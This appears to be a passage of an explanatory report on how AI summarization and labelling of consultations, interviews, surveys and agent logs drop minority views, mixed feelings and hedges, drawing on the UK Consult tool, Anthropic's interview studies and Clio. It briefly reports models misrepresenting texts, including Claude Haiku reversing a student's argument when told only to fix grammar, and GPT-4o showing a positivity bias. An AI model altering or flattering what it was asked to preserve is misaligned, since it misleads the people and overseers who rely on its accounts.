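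The Habermas Machine also has a different aim from a consultation summary, because it looks for a statement the whole group can endorse. All 100 people in the street example might accept "The council should make the street safer while protecting access and trade". A councillor who read only that sentence would not learn that 90 people wanted the closure or that eight opposed it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews criticism of the system and reports a recurring objection that endorsement is not enough, and that people must also be able to trace and contest how a system represents them.

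Scale is another obstacle. In a group of five, one dissenter is 20% of the participants, and the system can easily process every critique. If 50,000 people each wrote a critique, the critiques themselves would need to be summarized.

### A right to block a statement

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, point out that the voting rule lets even a slight majority override everyone else, and that the experiments show minority influence only on average. They propose a rule, based on the "proportional veto core", that would protect minorities in every discussion.

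Under this rule, a group can block a statement if its members all prefer the same large set of alternatives to it. For a group that makes up a share p of the participants, that set must contain more than 1 − p of the possible statements, so smaller groups need larger sets. The eight opponents of the street closure would all have to prefer the same 92% or more of the possible statements, and the two people worried about ambulances would need more than 98%.

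Suppose a model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority likes the insulting statement, it can win under the Habermas Machine's rule. Under the veto rule, two people in 100 could block it, because they prefer the other 99 statements.

This protection is limited because a veto can only remove statements. The two people could use it to get the ambulance route into the final text only if nearly all the alternatives already mentioned it. Chooi and colleagues tested the rule on preferences that ChatGPT generated for imaginary people, so its effect on real discussions is unknown.

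### Consult: counting themes for the UK government

The UK government runs around 600 consultations a year and has software called Consult for analysing them. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's May 2025 record, *Consult*, a language model (then GPT-4o) first judges whether each response agrees with the proposal. It then lists the topics in batches of responses, merges similar topics into a much shorter list and gives them neutral names. Finally, it assigns each response to the topics that fit it, so officials can count how many people raised each one. If a view drops off the list during merging, responses can't be assigned to it and it isn't counted.

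In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) tested Consult, software that assigns themes to consultation responses, on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as filler injections. Six experts checked the themes assigned to each response and left them unchanged for 60% of responses. The average F1 score, which measures how closely Consult's themes matched the experts', was 0.76. For example, if Consult assigns themes A and B and the expert chooses A, B and C, the score for that response is 0.8. In an earlier test, the F1 score between two reviewers was 0.81.

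The experts' corrections barely changed the ranking of the themes. On most questions, themes moved by less than one place on average, though on two of the six questions a single theme moved five places. The evaluators, who belong to the government team that built Consult, treat these rankings as the main influence on policy.

Rankings show little about rare views, so the evaluation's other counts are more useful here. Consult could label a response "Other" if its reason fitted none of the themes. It used the label 47 times, while the experts used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where an expert added "Other", Consult had recorded that the person gave no reason, so it could count people with unusual arguments as having given none.

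Not all of these were missing views, because the experts also used "Other" for general negativity and sometimes by mistake. When they looked again, they found that most of the missing themes had been on Consult's original long list. These themes were dropped when the software condensed the list and the officials approved a shorter one. Keeping more of the long list would probably save more minority views than using a better language model.

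The agreement figures may also be too high, because the experts saw Consult's answer before giving their own and spent a median of 23 seconds on each response. But people working alone also miss opinions. In an earlier test that DSIT describes, human labellers made procedural errors on 29 of 1,200 responses, some of which involved missing all or part of a response.

### Fifty thousand responses about water

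Consult later sorted responses to a review of the water industry in England and Wales. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that the sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and that experts spent 22 hours checking the results. Consult's F1 scores against two groups of human reviewers were 0.79 and 0.82, compared with 0.74 between the two groups.

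The announcement also says that Consult agreed with one or both groups almost 83% of the time, and that the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison favours the software because matching either of two answers is easier than matching one. If Consult matched each group 59% of the time and the matches were independent, it would match at least one of them 83% of the time. The F1 scores are a fairer comparison, and Consult still does slightly better on them.

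Rare views can be left out of the published summary after responses are sorted. When the Independent Water Commission (2025) asked people what they most wanted from the water system, 361 chose "other" and explained their answer. The summary lists the top five themes in these explanations, from nationalization (19%) to regulation and accountability (9%). A theme that 25 of these people raised, about 7%, would not appear on the list.

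Counts can also mislead because the number of people behind a view partly reflects how well someone organized them. More than 96% of the 50,114 responses the commission received came through four campaigns by organizations such as 38 Degrees and Surfers Against Sewage. The summary shows where campaign responses increased the totals and describes the campaigns in a separate section.

The commission's policy experts read the long submissions from regulators, companies and environmental groups individually instead of relying on counts, and the summary reports these submissions by type of organization. This protects an unusual legal or technical argument from being left out if a regulator makes it, but not if a member of the public makes it in a text box.

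Consult had a waiting list in July 2026, and the government plans to make it available to all departments in 2027, according to the UK government's *Consult* (2026).

### Local plans in England and AI policy in Canada

English councils have tried a tool called PlanAI on comments about local development plans. In an early trial, it cut the time needed to analyse them from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes, according to the housing ministry's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (MHCLG, 2026). At first, some of PlanAI's reports didn't show which issues many people had raised and which only a few had. Staff fixed this by adjusting the model's settings.

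One planning service let people opt out of AI summarizing. About 5% did, and staff analysed their responses by hand. MHCLG describes PlanAI's output as an impartial account of all responses but reports no test of whether it left any views out.

The Canadian government used four models, including Claude Haiku and GPT-5 nano, to analyse 64,600 responses about its AI strategy. It also used AI to analyse 32 papers and reports from its expert advisers, and published the original documents in full. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, Geist (2026) compared these documents with the government's summary. Some experts wanted regulation quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow the use of AI and put Canadian companies at a disadvantage. According to Geist, the summary left out most of these disagreements and presented trust in AI as a goal that everyone shared.

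This is one critic's reading, without counts, and the critic relied on ChatGPT and Perplexity to summarize the same reports. The comparison can't show whether the models or the officials who prepared the summary removed the disagreement. Anyone can repeat it, because the expert reports are public. But the government did not publish the survey responses, so outsiders can't check whether the summary treated the public's disagreements the same way.

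### Keeping rare views visible

The experience with Consult suggests a fairly simple safeguard, which is for officials to keep the long list of themes, publish a count for each and link every theme to the responses behind it. Consult already stores most of what this requires, and officials can search and filter the responses on a dashboard, according to a UK government press release. Readers of the published summary can't do this, but links would let them check whether "concerns about access" means parking or ambulances, and let respondents see where their comments had gone. Links can't reveal an opinion that has no theme, so someone would also have to read a sample of the responses under "Other" and "No reason given".

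Another option is to replace the single summary with several statements. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes a method for producing a set of statements that represent a group's different perspectives, and notes that developers could also prompt the Habermas Machine to highlight disagreement. Several statements can show a split that a single one would obscure, as when half of a product's reviewers are delighted and half are angry. A very small group could still be left out. If there were ten statements, one for every ten people, the eight opponents of the street closure would be too few to get one.

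Asking a language model to supply the missing objections instead would be risky. In *DOCKET*, 60% of the claims in model-written comments on proposed US regulations concerned procedure, compared with 16% in people's comments, and claims based on experience almost disappeared. A model might suggest that the council consult more widely, but it would have no information about the care home.

In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested a display that combines proportional and equal coverage. An AI interviewer asked people about their work and their views on topics such as the minimum wage. A map then showed every interviewee as a figure, placed by how strongly a model predicted they would support a proposal, so users could see the spread of opinion. The system also selected three people with different positions and asked users to explore all three through interview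 excerpts and audio. A rare position could therefore get as much attention as a common one without looking equally common.

In a randomized experiment with 181 people, all of whom saw decisions go against their preferences, those who used the map considered the process more legitimate and reported more trust and a better understanding of others. They were not consistently more willing to talk to people who disagreed with them. The experiment measured how people felt about the process, so they might have felt just as reassured by a map that put people in the wrong places. Users could correct their own position if they thought the model had misjudged it, which people left out of a written summary usually can't do.

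## Interviews and open survey answers: what happens to mixed feelings

In interviews and open survey answers, where people reply in their own words, someone may welcome a change and dread it in the same sentence. A consultation summary that counts supporters and opponents puts that person on one side. Researchers now use language models to analyse thousands of such answers, often by having the model label each one, and mixed feelings can disappear at that stage, before anyone writes a summary.

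### Measuring ambivalence

Psychologists who study attitudes measure ambivalence by asking two questions instead of one. People rate how positive they feel about something while ignoring anything negative, then rate how negative they feel while ignoring anything positive. In *Let's Not Be Indifferent about (Attitudinal) Ambivalence*, Thompson, Zanna and Griffin (1995) combined the positive rating, P, and the negative rating, N, in a formula known as the Griffin index:

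ambivalence = (P + N)/2 − |P − N|

The first term is the average strength of the two feelings, and the second subtracts the gap between them. If both ratings run from 0 to 6, someone with two ratings of 6 scores 6, and someone with two ratings of 0 scores 0. Both people have a net sentiment (P − N) of zero. Someone with a positive rating of 6 and a negative rating of 0 scores −3.

The formula can also be written as three times the weaker feeling minus the stronger one, all divided by two. Losing a point of the weaker feeling therefore lowers the index by 1.5, while losing a point of the stronger one raises it by 0.5. A summary writer who is short of space will probably cut the weaker feeling first, which lowers the index.

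Suppose an employee rates a new job at P = 5 and N = 4. The table shows what three invented summaries might convey.

| Text | P | N | Net sentiment | Griffin index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's own account | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Summary that plays down the complaints | 5 | 1 | 4 | −1 |
| Summary that mutes both feelings | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Summary that exaggerates both feelings | 6 | 5 | 1 | 4.5 |

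Only the first summary changes net sentiment, so a measure of sentiment shift, like the one Alessa and colleagues applied to product reviews, would probably miss the other two.

Averages can mislead in the opposite direction. If 50 people rate a policy at 6 and 0 and another 50 rate it at 0 and 6, the average ratings are 3 and 3, which give an index of 3 even though every individual scores −3. Researchers therefore have to calculate the index for each person before averaging, or they will mistake disagreement between people for ambivalence within them.

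### One hope per person, several worries

The largest study of this kind is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026. Over one week in December 2025, 80,508 users of the company's chatbot, Claude, took part in text interviews about their hopes and fears for AI. They came from 159 countries and wrote in 70 languages. A version of Claude asked a fixed set of questions and adapted its follow-ups to the answers. Other versions of Claude then sorted the transcripts into categories.

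The classifiers assigned each person one primary hope but recorded every concern in the interview, an average of 2.3 per person. The percentages for hopes and concerns are therefore not comparable. The most common hope was "professional excellence" (18.8%), and the most common concern was unreliability (26.7%).

Other figures in the report suggest that the single label leaves out a lot. Learning was the primary hope of 8.4% of respondents, but 33% discussed learning as a benefit somewhere in the interview. Free time was the primary hope of 11.1%, but 50% mentioned saving time. The categories don't match exactly, and a benefit someone has noticed isn't always a hope. Even so, a summary based only on the primary labels would miss most of the people who valued AI for learning.

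The researchers also had each transcript rated for overall sentiment toward AI on a scale from 1 to 7. They counted scores of 5 or more as positive, which gave a worldwide figure of 67%. A chart of regions puts the average rate of negative sentiment at 33%. Because those two figures add up to 100%, the chart seems to count a neutral 4 as negative. A person with strong hopes and equally strong fears could well score 4, as could someone with no feelings about AI, and the chart would show both as negative.

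### Five tensions

Anthropic nevertheless reported that individuals felt both hope and alarm, rather than splitting into hopeful and alarmed camps. That finding came from a separate analysis of five pairs of benefits and harms. For each pair, classifiers checked whether a person had discussed the benefit, the harm or both in any detail, and whether they spoke from experience or expectation.

| Benefit | Discussed by | Harm | Discussed by |
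|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 33% | Weaker thinking skills | 17% |
| Better decisions | 22% | Unreliability | 37% |
| Emotional support | 16% | Emotional dependence | 12% |
| Saving time | 50% | Time savings that prove illusory | 18% |
| Economic opportunity | 28% | Economic displacement | 18% |

The classifiers scored the two sides of the emotional pair separately, so a person could count on both. According to the report, 22% of people raised at least one side. The 16% who raised one side and the 12% who raised the other add up to 28%, so about 6% of respondents raised both. If the two topics were unrelated, the overlap would be about 1.9% (16% of 12%). The actual figure is about three times as high, which matches the ratio in the report.

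About three in eight respondents who valued AI's emotional support also raised the danger of dependence. A summary could leave out this overlap and state only that 16% of respondents valued the support while 12% worried about dependence. Both figures would be correct, but many readers would picture two separate groups.

The ratio of actual to expected overlap ranged from 1.6 to 3.0 across the five pairs. A high ratio doesn't mean a tension is common. For saving time, even the lowest ratio implies that about 14% of respondents discussed both sides, more than twice as many as for emotional support. The ratio for saving time can't exceed 2, because half of all respondents mentioned the benefit. Even if everyone who mentioned the harm had also mentioned the benefit, the overlap would have been only twice the expected level.

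This weakens one of the report's arguments. Anthropic acknowledges that the interview asked for hopes first and then for ways AI could develop that would conflict with them, which might have led people to give matching pairs. It argues that such an effect should be roughly uniform, whereas the ratios varied between tensions and groups. But some of that variation would arise because people mention some benefits more often than others.

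The report's other reply is more persuasive. People who were excited about emotional support worried more about becoming dependent on it than about being denied it. The question about conflicts with their vision would not by itself have produced that pattern.

Long answers may also cause some of the overlap. Someone who writes three pages will mention more benefits and more harms than someone who writes three lines, so even unrelated topics will tend to appear together. Comparing each pair with mismatched pairs, such as emotional support and economic displacement, would show how much of the overlap comes from answer length.

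Mentioning a benefit and a harm is also weaker evidence of ambivalence than having strong feelings about both. The classifiers recorded whether a topic came up, not how strongly the person felt, so their labels don't include the ratings required to calculate the Griffin index. A lawyer who finds AI useful for contracts and notes that it makes mistakes may not feel torn.

### Experience and expectation

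Hybrid Horizons' *What do you want from AI?*, a commentary on the study, quotes further results from the study's appendix. The average correlation between benefits and harms was 0.20 for those people had experienced and 0.07 for those they expected. The commentary concludes that people discover a helpful tool's downsides by using it rather than foreseeing them.

The interviews can't establish this, because each person took part only once. The comparison also seems to leave out people who have enjoyed a benefit and fear a harm that hasn't happened yet. For emotional support, Hybrid Horizons gives a ratio of 4.69 among experienced accounts. Since 13% of respondents had experienced the support and 5% had seen dependence, that ratio implies that about 3% had experience of both, half of the 6% who raised both sides. Most of the rest had probably experienced the support and feared dependence.

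Anthropic's follow-up report on the same interviews, *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), also found that among people whose work had not slowed down, those who reported larger gains in speed were more likely to see AI as a threat to their jobs. Those whose work had slowed down were also more worried, so the relationship was U-shaped. A summary stating that people who benefit from AI feel good about it would be wrong about many of those who had gained most.

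The follow-up also shows why a classifier shouldn't count silence on a topic as "no effect". In 42% of interviews, people gave no clear indication of how AI had affected their productivity. Some may have seen no effect, but others may not have mentioned one. Anthropic recommends confirming the results with structured surveys that ask about these topics directly.

### Checking the classifiers and the sample

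The main report gives no figures for how often its classifiers agreed with human readers. In an earlier study of about 4.5 million Claude conversations, Anthropic revised its definitions and prompts until Claude's labels matched human labels more than 80% of the time. Those labels covered different categories, so the result doesn't show that the main report's classifiers were accurate.

Raw agreement would also be a poor test for the rarer topics. Only 12% of respondents discussed emotional dependence, so a classifier that labeled every respondent "no" would agree with an accurate reader 88% of the time. A useful check would report what share of the real cases the classifier found and what share of its positive labels were correct.

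Classification errors could also make people seem ambivalent when they weren't. One graduate student described telling Claude things that felt impossible to tell a partner, and compared it to an emotional affair. A classifier might label that one remark as evidence of both support and dependence. If it did this often, the overlap between support and dependence would partly reflect how the model labels such remarks. Human readers could test for this by marking the passage that supports each label.

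The respondents were active Claude users who had chosen to take part, so they had probably found AI more useful than most people have. They also knew that the company that makes Claude would read their answers. The results therefore can't show how common mixed feelings are in the general population. These limits matter less for judging how labelling affects the answers, since a single label can hide mixed feelings in any sample.

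### Rating each emotion separately

In a pilot with 1,250 professionals, Anthropic (2025) used a method closer to the one in attitude research. A model rated the intensity of several emotions in each interview, so a high score for satisfaction didn't lower the score for worry. Game developers and visual artists showed both high satisfaction and elevated worry, which a single scale would have placed somewhere in the middle.

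The published results describe whole professions, however, so high averages for both emotions could come from different people. In the pilot's general sample of 1,000 workers, 65% said in a survey that they were satisfied with AI's role in their work, and 55% expressed anxiety in the interviews about its effect on their future. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least 20% must have been both satisfied and anxious. This minimum depends on a classifier's count of anxious people, but not on whether benefits and harms tend to come up together.

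Anthropic also notes that a text interview can't capture tone of voice, facial expression or body language. "It's fine, I suppose" may express contentment or resignation, and a model can't reliably distinguish the two from the words alone.

### The same quotes with broader conclusions

Unlike the studies above, Ronaghi, Aveling and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis in Applied Health Services*, include a small-scale human analysis of the same interviews for comparison. They studied diabetes care at 12 federally funded US health centers and had 167 interviews, totalling about 1.3 million words. At the pace of their manual trial, one researcher would have needed nearly two years to analyse them all.

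The team compared how a researcher and GPT-4o analyzed four topics, including the relationship between patients and staff, in six interviews. A search program picked out relevant excerpts, and the model then wrote short statements, each with a supporting quote. The researcher and the model often chose the same quotes. But the model's statements frequently left out context and presented one person's remark as a description of the whole health center, while the researcher had read every transcript from that center.

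A quote under each statement makes it easy to confirm that someone said the words, but it doesn't show whether colleagues disagreed or whether the same person later took a different view. The researchers ended up using the model's statements mainly to find passages, and returned to the transcripts to interpret them. They found that the model overgeneralized, but they don't report how often.

They also noticed a "positivity bias" in GPT-4o, which emphasized what the centers were doing well and underreported their difficulties. To counter this, the team paired each question with a second one about barriers and challenges. Like the separate ratings of positive and negative feelings, this gives each side its own space. But if a nurse praises a new system and complains about it in one sentence, the two halves may end up under different questions, and a reader may not realize that they came from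 the same person.

In another part of the project, OpenAI's o1 combined researchers' notes from all 12 centers. In the section on remote appointments, the researcher described a main benefit, better access for patients who lived far away or had trouble traveling, and drawbacks including poor connections and some patients' preference for seeing a doctor in person. The model's version attributed differences in use to providers' preferences and patients' comfort with technology. It was accurate but left out what people liked or disliked about the appointments. This is one example chosen to illustrate a difference, and it concerns organizations rather than one person's mixed feelings.

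### When experts are unsure what someone values

Some interviews are hard to interpret because people express their motives only indirectly. In *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?*, Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues (2026) tested whether models are uncertain in the same places as experts. They used 12 two-hour interviews with people in China about their hopes, anxieties and family concerns. Six experts each chose the most prominent values in every interview from a standard list of 58, and the researchers grouped these choices into ten broad values, such as security. The experts' agreement was only 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement.

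Four open models (Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 3.2 and an 8B version of DeepSeek-R1) ranked the ten broad values under eight combinations of prompt and text length. Qwen's top three values matched the experts' majority choice almost as well as a typical expert's did (F1 score of 56.6 against 58.2). It was much worse at ordering the three values.

To measure uncertainty, the researchers calculated how much each model's answers varied between prompts and how much the experts' answers varied between people. The two were only loosely correlated, from 0.31 for DeepSeek to 0.46 for Qwen, so the values on which the experts disagreed were often not the ones on which a model's answers varied.

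| Source of answers | Typical variation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.147 | 0.089 to 0.205 |
| Qwen | 0.202 | 0.133 to 0.270 |
| DeepSeek | 0.254 | 0.199 to 0.303 |
| Mistral | 0.280 | 0.232 to 0.314 |
| Experts | 0.252 | 0.155 to 0.338 |

Kostina and colleagues describe Llama and Qwen as overconfident because the two models varied less than the experts. The evidence for this is weak, since there were only 12 interviews and both models' intervals overlap with the experts'. The amount of variation is also a poor test of overconfidence. DeepSeek varied almost exactly as much as the experts, but its F1 score was just 24.9, so much of its variation was probably error.

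The comparison also equates a model's sensitivity to wording with disagreement between trained readers. An expert may hesitate because the interviewee described saving money sometimes as a duty and sometimes as a way to be free, while a model may change its answer because the prompt listed the values differently. Asking the experts and the model to divide 100 points among the possible values would measure doubt about each interview more directly.

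All four models chose security far more often than the experts did. If this carried over into written summaries, people with different motives would all seem to be looking for safety. The researchers suggest that the models may also be detecting something the experts missed, and their study can't rule this out.

### Choosing one of six emotions

Some researchers don't let models give a mixed answer. In *So Many Opinions, So Many LLMs*, Akinde, Akinde and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Perplexity Sonar Pro classify comments from a survey of US university students. The models had to label each comment as joy, surprise, love, anger, sadness or fear, with no option for "neutral" or "mixed". The program also limited their answers to five tokens, too few to explain a choice.

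The paper mentions gratitude mixed with exhaustion and hope tempered by skepticism as typical of survey answers. Under these rules, a grateful but exhausted student is counted as either joyful or sad. If the university reported that 19% of comments expressed joy, readers couldn't tell how many of those students had also described a problem.

The comments had no human labels, so the researchers used agreement between the models as a sign of reliability. Each of the four models labelled 46 of the 293 comments from 2021 as angry, but matching totals don't show that they chose the same 46. Even if they did, all four could have made the same mistakes, and they all chose from the same options, which excluded ambivalence. Also, each model's counts for 2019 add up to 262, although the paper describes only 142 comments from that year.

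Models can also add feelings that the source doesn't express. *LLM-assisted sentiment analysis for integrated computational and qualitative mixed methods education research* (Gonzalez, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) examined 151 written reflections by 51 students on a course in Japan. A researcher extracted 535 passages about language and communication, then the researcher and Llama 3 8B each labelled every passage positive, negative or neutral. One student wrote of having experience in Tagalog and Spanish. The researcher considered this neutral, but the model labelled it positive and added that the student could say certain phrases well.

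Agreement between the researcher and the model, measured by kappa, was 0.52 for the first set of reflections and 0.64 and 0.67 for the two later sets. These figures may overstate agreement, because the team adjusted the prompt to raise kappa and reported no test on new passages.

Gonzalez and colleagues labelled short passages and counted the positive and negative ones separately, which kept more of the students' mixed feelings than one label per student would have. A student with three positive and three negative passages could be told apart from a student with neither. The method still fails when one passage contains both feelings, and it works only if each passage stays linked to the student who wrote it.

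### Revision that strengthens both kinds of feeling

A model can distort the emotions in a text without flattening them. In a study of how language models change people's writing, Abdulhai and colleagues examined 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay using an expert's comments. The researchers gave the original drafts and the same comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model, then compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

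The paper measured emotion with a dictionary that links words to positive or negative sentiment. When the models made general revisions, positive language rose by 37% to 54% and negative language by 24% to 38%. The students' own revisions typically changed each emotion by less than 5%. The models' increases are smaller than the rough doubling of both kinds of language described in the paper's introduction.

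Suppose a draft contains four positive and three negative words per 100. Increases of 45% in positive words and 31% in negative words, near the middle of those ranges, would raise the counts to 5.8 and 3.9. Net sentiment, the positive count minus the negative, would rise from 1 to 1.9, which suggests a more favourable essay. Separate scores would show that negative language had also increased.

Counting emotional words can't show whether the writer's mixed feelings survived. For example, "Self-driving cars will prevent fatal crashes" contains negative words but expresses a hope. The models also cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and removed personal anecdotes. An essay can therefore gain emotional words while losing the "I" that showed who was hopeful or afraid.

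One student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the disadvantages, so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Claude Haiku had instructions to correct only the grammar, but it deleted the "perhaps" and reversed the comparison. In its version, the disadvantages did not outweigh the advantages, but America was still not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently.

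These results come from revisions, so they don't show how models change the feelings expressed in a text when they summarize it. A revision has room to strengthen both sides because it can grow, but a summary has to cut something. Emotional intensity fell in the chains of retellings that Ghafouri and Ferrara studied, where the text became much shorter. The difference in length may explain the contrast, but the two studies also used different models, texts and measures of emotion.

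### What a direct test would measure

None of these studies scored positive and negative feelings separately in both a text and a model's summary of it, so the evidence that summaries lose mixed feelings is indirect. The studies show that common labelling methods can't record mixed feelings and that models sometimes favour one side, but not how often a summary removes the other side.

In a direct test, people could write about something that matters to them, such as a change of job, and rate their positive and negative feelings about it from 0 to 6. Models and human writers would summarize each account under the same instruction and word limit. New readers would then see either the original or one summary and estimate the author's two ratings.

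The comparison needs people who read the originals, because readers can misjudge feelings even from a full account. Suppose an author rates their positive feelings 5 and their negative feelings 4. Readers of the original estimate 5 and 3, and readers of a summary estimate 5 and 1. The summary then accounts for two of the three points of negative feeling lost. Human-written summaries of the same length would show whether the model lost more than a person would have.

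The sources should also include accounts by people whose feelings are one-sided or who don't care. Otherwise, a model that added "but there were also concerns" to every summary would look excellent. The weaker feeling should come first in half of the mixed accounts, because a model that favours the start of a text would otherwise seem to favour one emotion.

Readers should also say whether the same person had both feelings about the same thing. "The staff expressed relief and regret" mentions both feelings but could describe two separate groups. For summaries of many interviews, readers could estimate what share of people held both views. In Anthropic's figures on emotional support, about 6% of respondents did, so a summary that led most readers to guess zero would have failed.

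Researchers could run a first version of the test on the transcripts of Anthropic's 1,250 pilot interviews, which the company released with participants' consent. The interviewees didn't rate their positive and negative feelings about AI in this way, so readers of the full transcripts would have to supply the ratings. The same experiment could compare an ordinary request for a summary with an instruction to report each person's positive and negative feelings and how strong each was.

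## Summaries read in place of the record by overseers and officials

Some readers rely on a summary to judge what a person or a computer program did, or to decide a policy. They may be unable to check the original because it is too long, confidential or already deleted. Losing a hedge can make them too trusting or too suspicious. If an engineer writes "the valve probably closed" and the summary reads "the valve closed", an inspector misses a warning. If a witness says "I think he had something in his hand" and the police report omits "I think", a suspicion looks like an established fact. A measure of certainty distortion would count both changes as inflated certainty, without distinguishing their opposite effects on the reader.

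### Compressed transcripts of medical videos

*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* measured how often compressing a text hid a warning from the model judging it. The researchers used 74 long Japanese YouTube videos on subjects such as cancer treatment and HPV vaccines. One researcher had labelled 64 of them "Fake", meaning false or misleading in a way that could harm viewers' health, and 10 "Real".

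A language model, calm3-22b-chat, classified each video from its title, its description and one of four versions of its transcript. These were the full text, a summary by Qwen2 7B, material selected by a retrieval program, and health-related sentences that a model had copied word for word. The researchers call this last method screening.

| Version of the transcript | Fake videos classed as Real (of 64) | Real videos classed as Fake (of 10) | Accuracy |
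|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 1 | 6 | 90.5% |
| Summary | 32 | 2 | 54.1% |
| Retrieval | 14 | 3 | 77.0% |
| Screening | 9 | 4 | 82.4% |

With summaries, the classifier let through half of the harmful videos. With full transcripts, it let through one.

The accuracy figures make the classifier's performance with full transcripts look better than it was, because most of the videos were harmful. A program that labelled every video "Fake" would have scored 86.5%, more than the classifier scored with any compressed version. With full transcripts, the classifier nearly did this, flagging 69 of the 74 videos. Giving harmful and sound videos equal weight, its average success rate was 69% with full transcripts, 65% with summaries, 74% with retrieval and 73% with screening. The experiment therefore shows that compression made the classifier less likely to label videos "Fake", but not that retrieval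 or screening made it worse at telling harmful videos from sound ones. One changed verdict on a sound video would move these averages by five points, so the differences between them mean little. Still, for a service meant to catch harmful advice, the additional harmful videos missed after compression would be a more serious error than sound videos wrongly flagged.

Several changes in the summaries' wording might explain this. Conversational hedges such as "kind of" and "I feel that" fell from about 5 per 100 words to 0.9, while formal ones such as "it is considered that" rose to 0.5. Positive emotional words became about a quarter rarer and negative ones about an eighth rarer. Institutional and technical terms made up a larger share of the text. The summaries read less like speech and more like a medical article. But words expressing certainty also became rarer in a separate dictionary count,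 so the summaries hadn't simply become more assertive.

The researchers measured these changes in wording, but they could only infer that the changes affected the verdicts. Lost hedges can't be the whole explanation, because screening left the hedge rates roughly unchanged and still led to nine misses. Screening's main fault was omission, as it picked out only 192 of the 845 health-related sentences in eight videos that a researcher annotated. A direct test would restore the hedges to the summaries and rerun the same classifier.

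Both models are small and old, and a better summarizer might do less damage. The experiment also used a program as the reader. People might react similarly, since Ghafouri and Ferrara's human readers rated relayed texts as more credible than the originals, but the Japanese study did not test this.

### How AI companies study usage

AI companies have far more conversations than their staff could read, and reading them would invade users' privacy. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for studying how people use Claude. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done. A program groups similar answers, and a model writes a title and description for each group. The system then sorts the groups into broader categories over further rounds. Analysts see the descriptions but not the conversations.

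Clio cost only $48.81 for 100,000 conversations. To test its accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that the summaries preserved topics, but the test didn't cover doubt or mixed feelings. Artificial chats written to fit a category are also probably easier to classify than real ones.

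Clio also discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, to protect privacy. A rare use of Claude can therefore disappear, just as a rare opinion can drop out of a consultation summary, although Clio's designers intended the omission.

Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a 2026 pilot in which Anthropic let groups from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organization METR each study about 250,000 conversations. The groups received only categories and percentages, so they couldn't check whether a badly worded question had produced misleading categories. They first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats that they could read, but some questions that worked there still gave misleading results on Claude conversations.

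Anthropic warns in *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) that the descriptions sometimes "assume the worst". The prompt is slightly weighted towards groups that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and Claude tends to name a problem even when it is minor. For example, it may label a correct answer given without hedging as "overconfidence". If a question asks for a fault in every conversation, Claude will supply one. Compression can therefore make ordinary behaviour look suspicious, whereas in the medical videos it hid warnings. Anthropic recommends offering an answer such as "nothing notable" and advises against using the descriptions to estimate how common a harm is.

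Published accuracy figures don't show how often this happens. In the 2024 validation, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their group's description, but that check covered only topics, not judgments about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions. The Oxford group's early finding that Claude's warmth correlates with positive feelings in users depends on such judgments. Claude assessed both sides of each conversation, so its own idea of a friendly exchange could explain part of the correlation.

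METR compared Claude's estimates of how long programming tasks would take with times recorded in an earlier study of developers, and found a correlation. This is a better kind of check, though METR used it for a different question.

### What three layers can do to a hedge

A system like this puts several layers of summary between a conversation and the person who reads about it. Suppose that each layer keeps a hedge with probability 0.6, regardless of what happened at the other layers. The chance that the hedge survives three layers is:

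0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216

If each layer of summary kept the hedge in 60% of hedged statements, 600 of 1,000 would still be hedged after the first layer, 360 after the second and 216 after the third. The 60% rate is illustrative and was not measured in Clio.

The calculation also assumes that every hedge is equally easy to lose. But "perhaps" is easier to cut than "the evidence does not show whether", which may be the main point of a sentence. If half the hedges have a 0.9 chance of surviving each layer and the other half have a 0.3 chance, the average is 0.6 at the first layer, but the hedges that reach later layers are mostly the durable ones. If the same model uses the same criteria each time, it might even keep exactly the same hedges at every layer.

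| Assumption | Left after one layer | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every hedge has a 0.6 chance | 60% | 36% | 22% |
| Half have a 0.9 chance, half 0.3 | 60% | 45% | 38% |
| The same hedges survive every time | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Survival can also fall below 22%. Each layer usually has less space than the one before, so later layers may cut more. A first layer might also weaken "we really can't tell whether" to "possibly", and the next would then only have to drop one word to remove the doubt. Belem and colleagues studied repeated paraphrases and found that the changes levelled off in science but continued in radiology.

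When one summary is made from another, a lost hedge can be reliably restored only with access to the original record. Checking the final summary against that record is therefore more useful than checking it against the summary it was made from.

### Notes on what an agent did

Companies also use model-written descriptions to follow the work of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. In one economic study, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code. A user who comes back to a finished task may also read an account of it instead of the full log.

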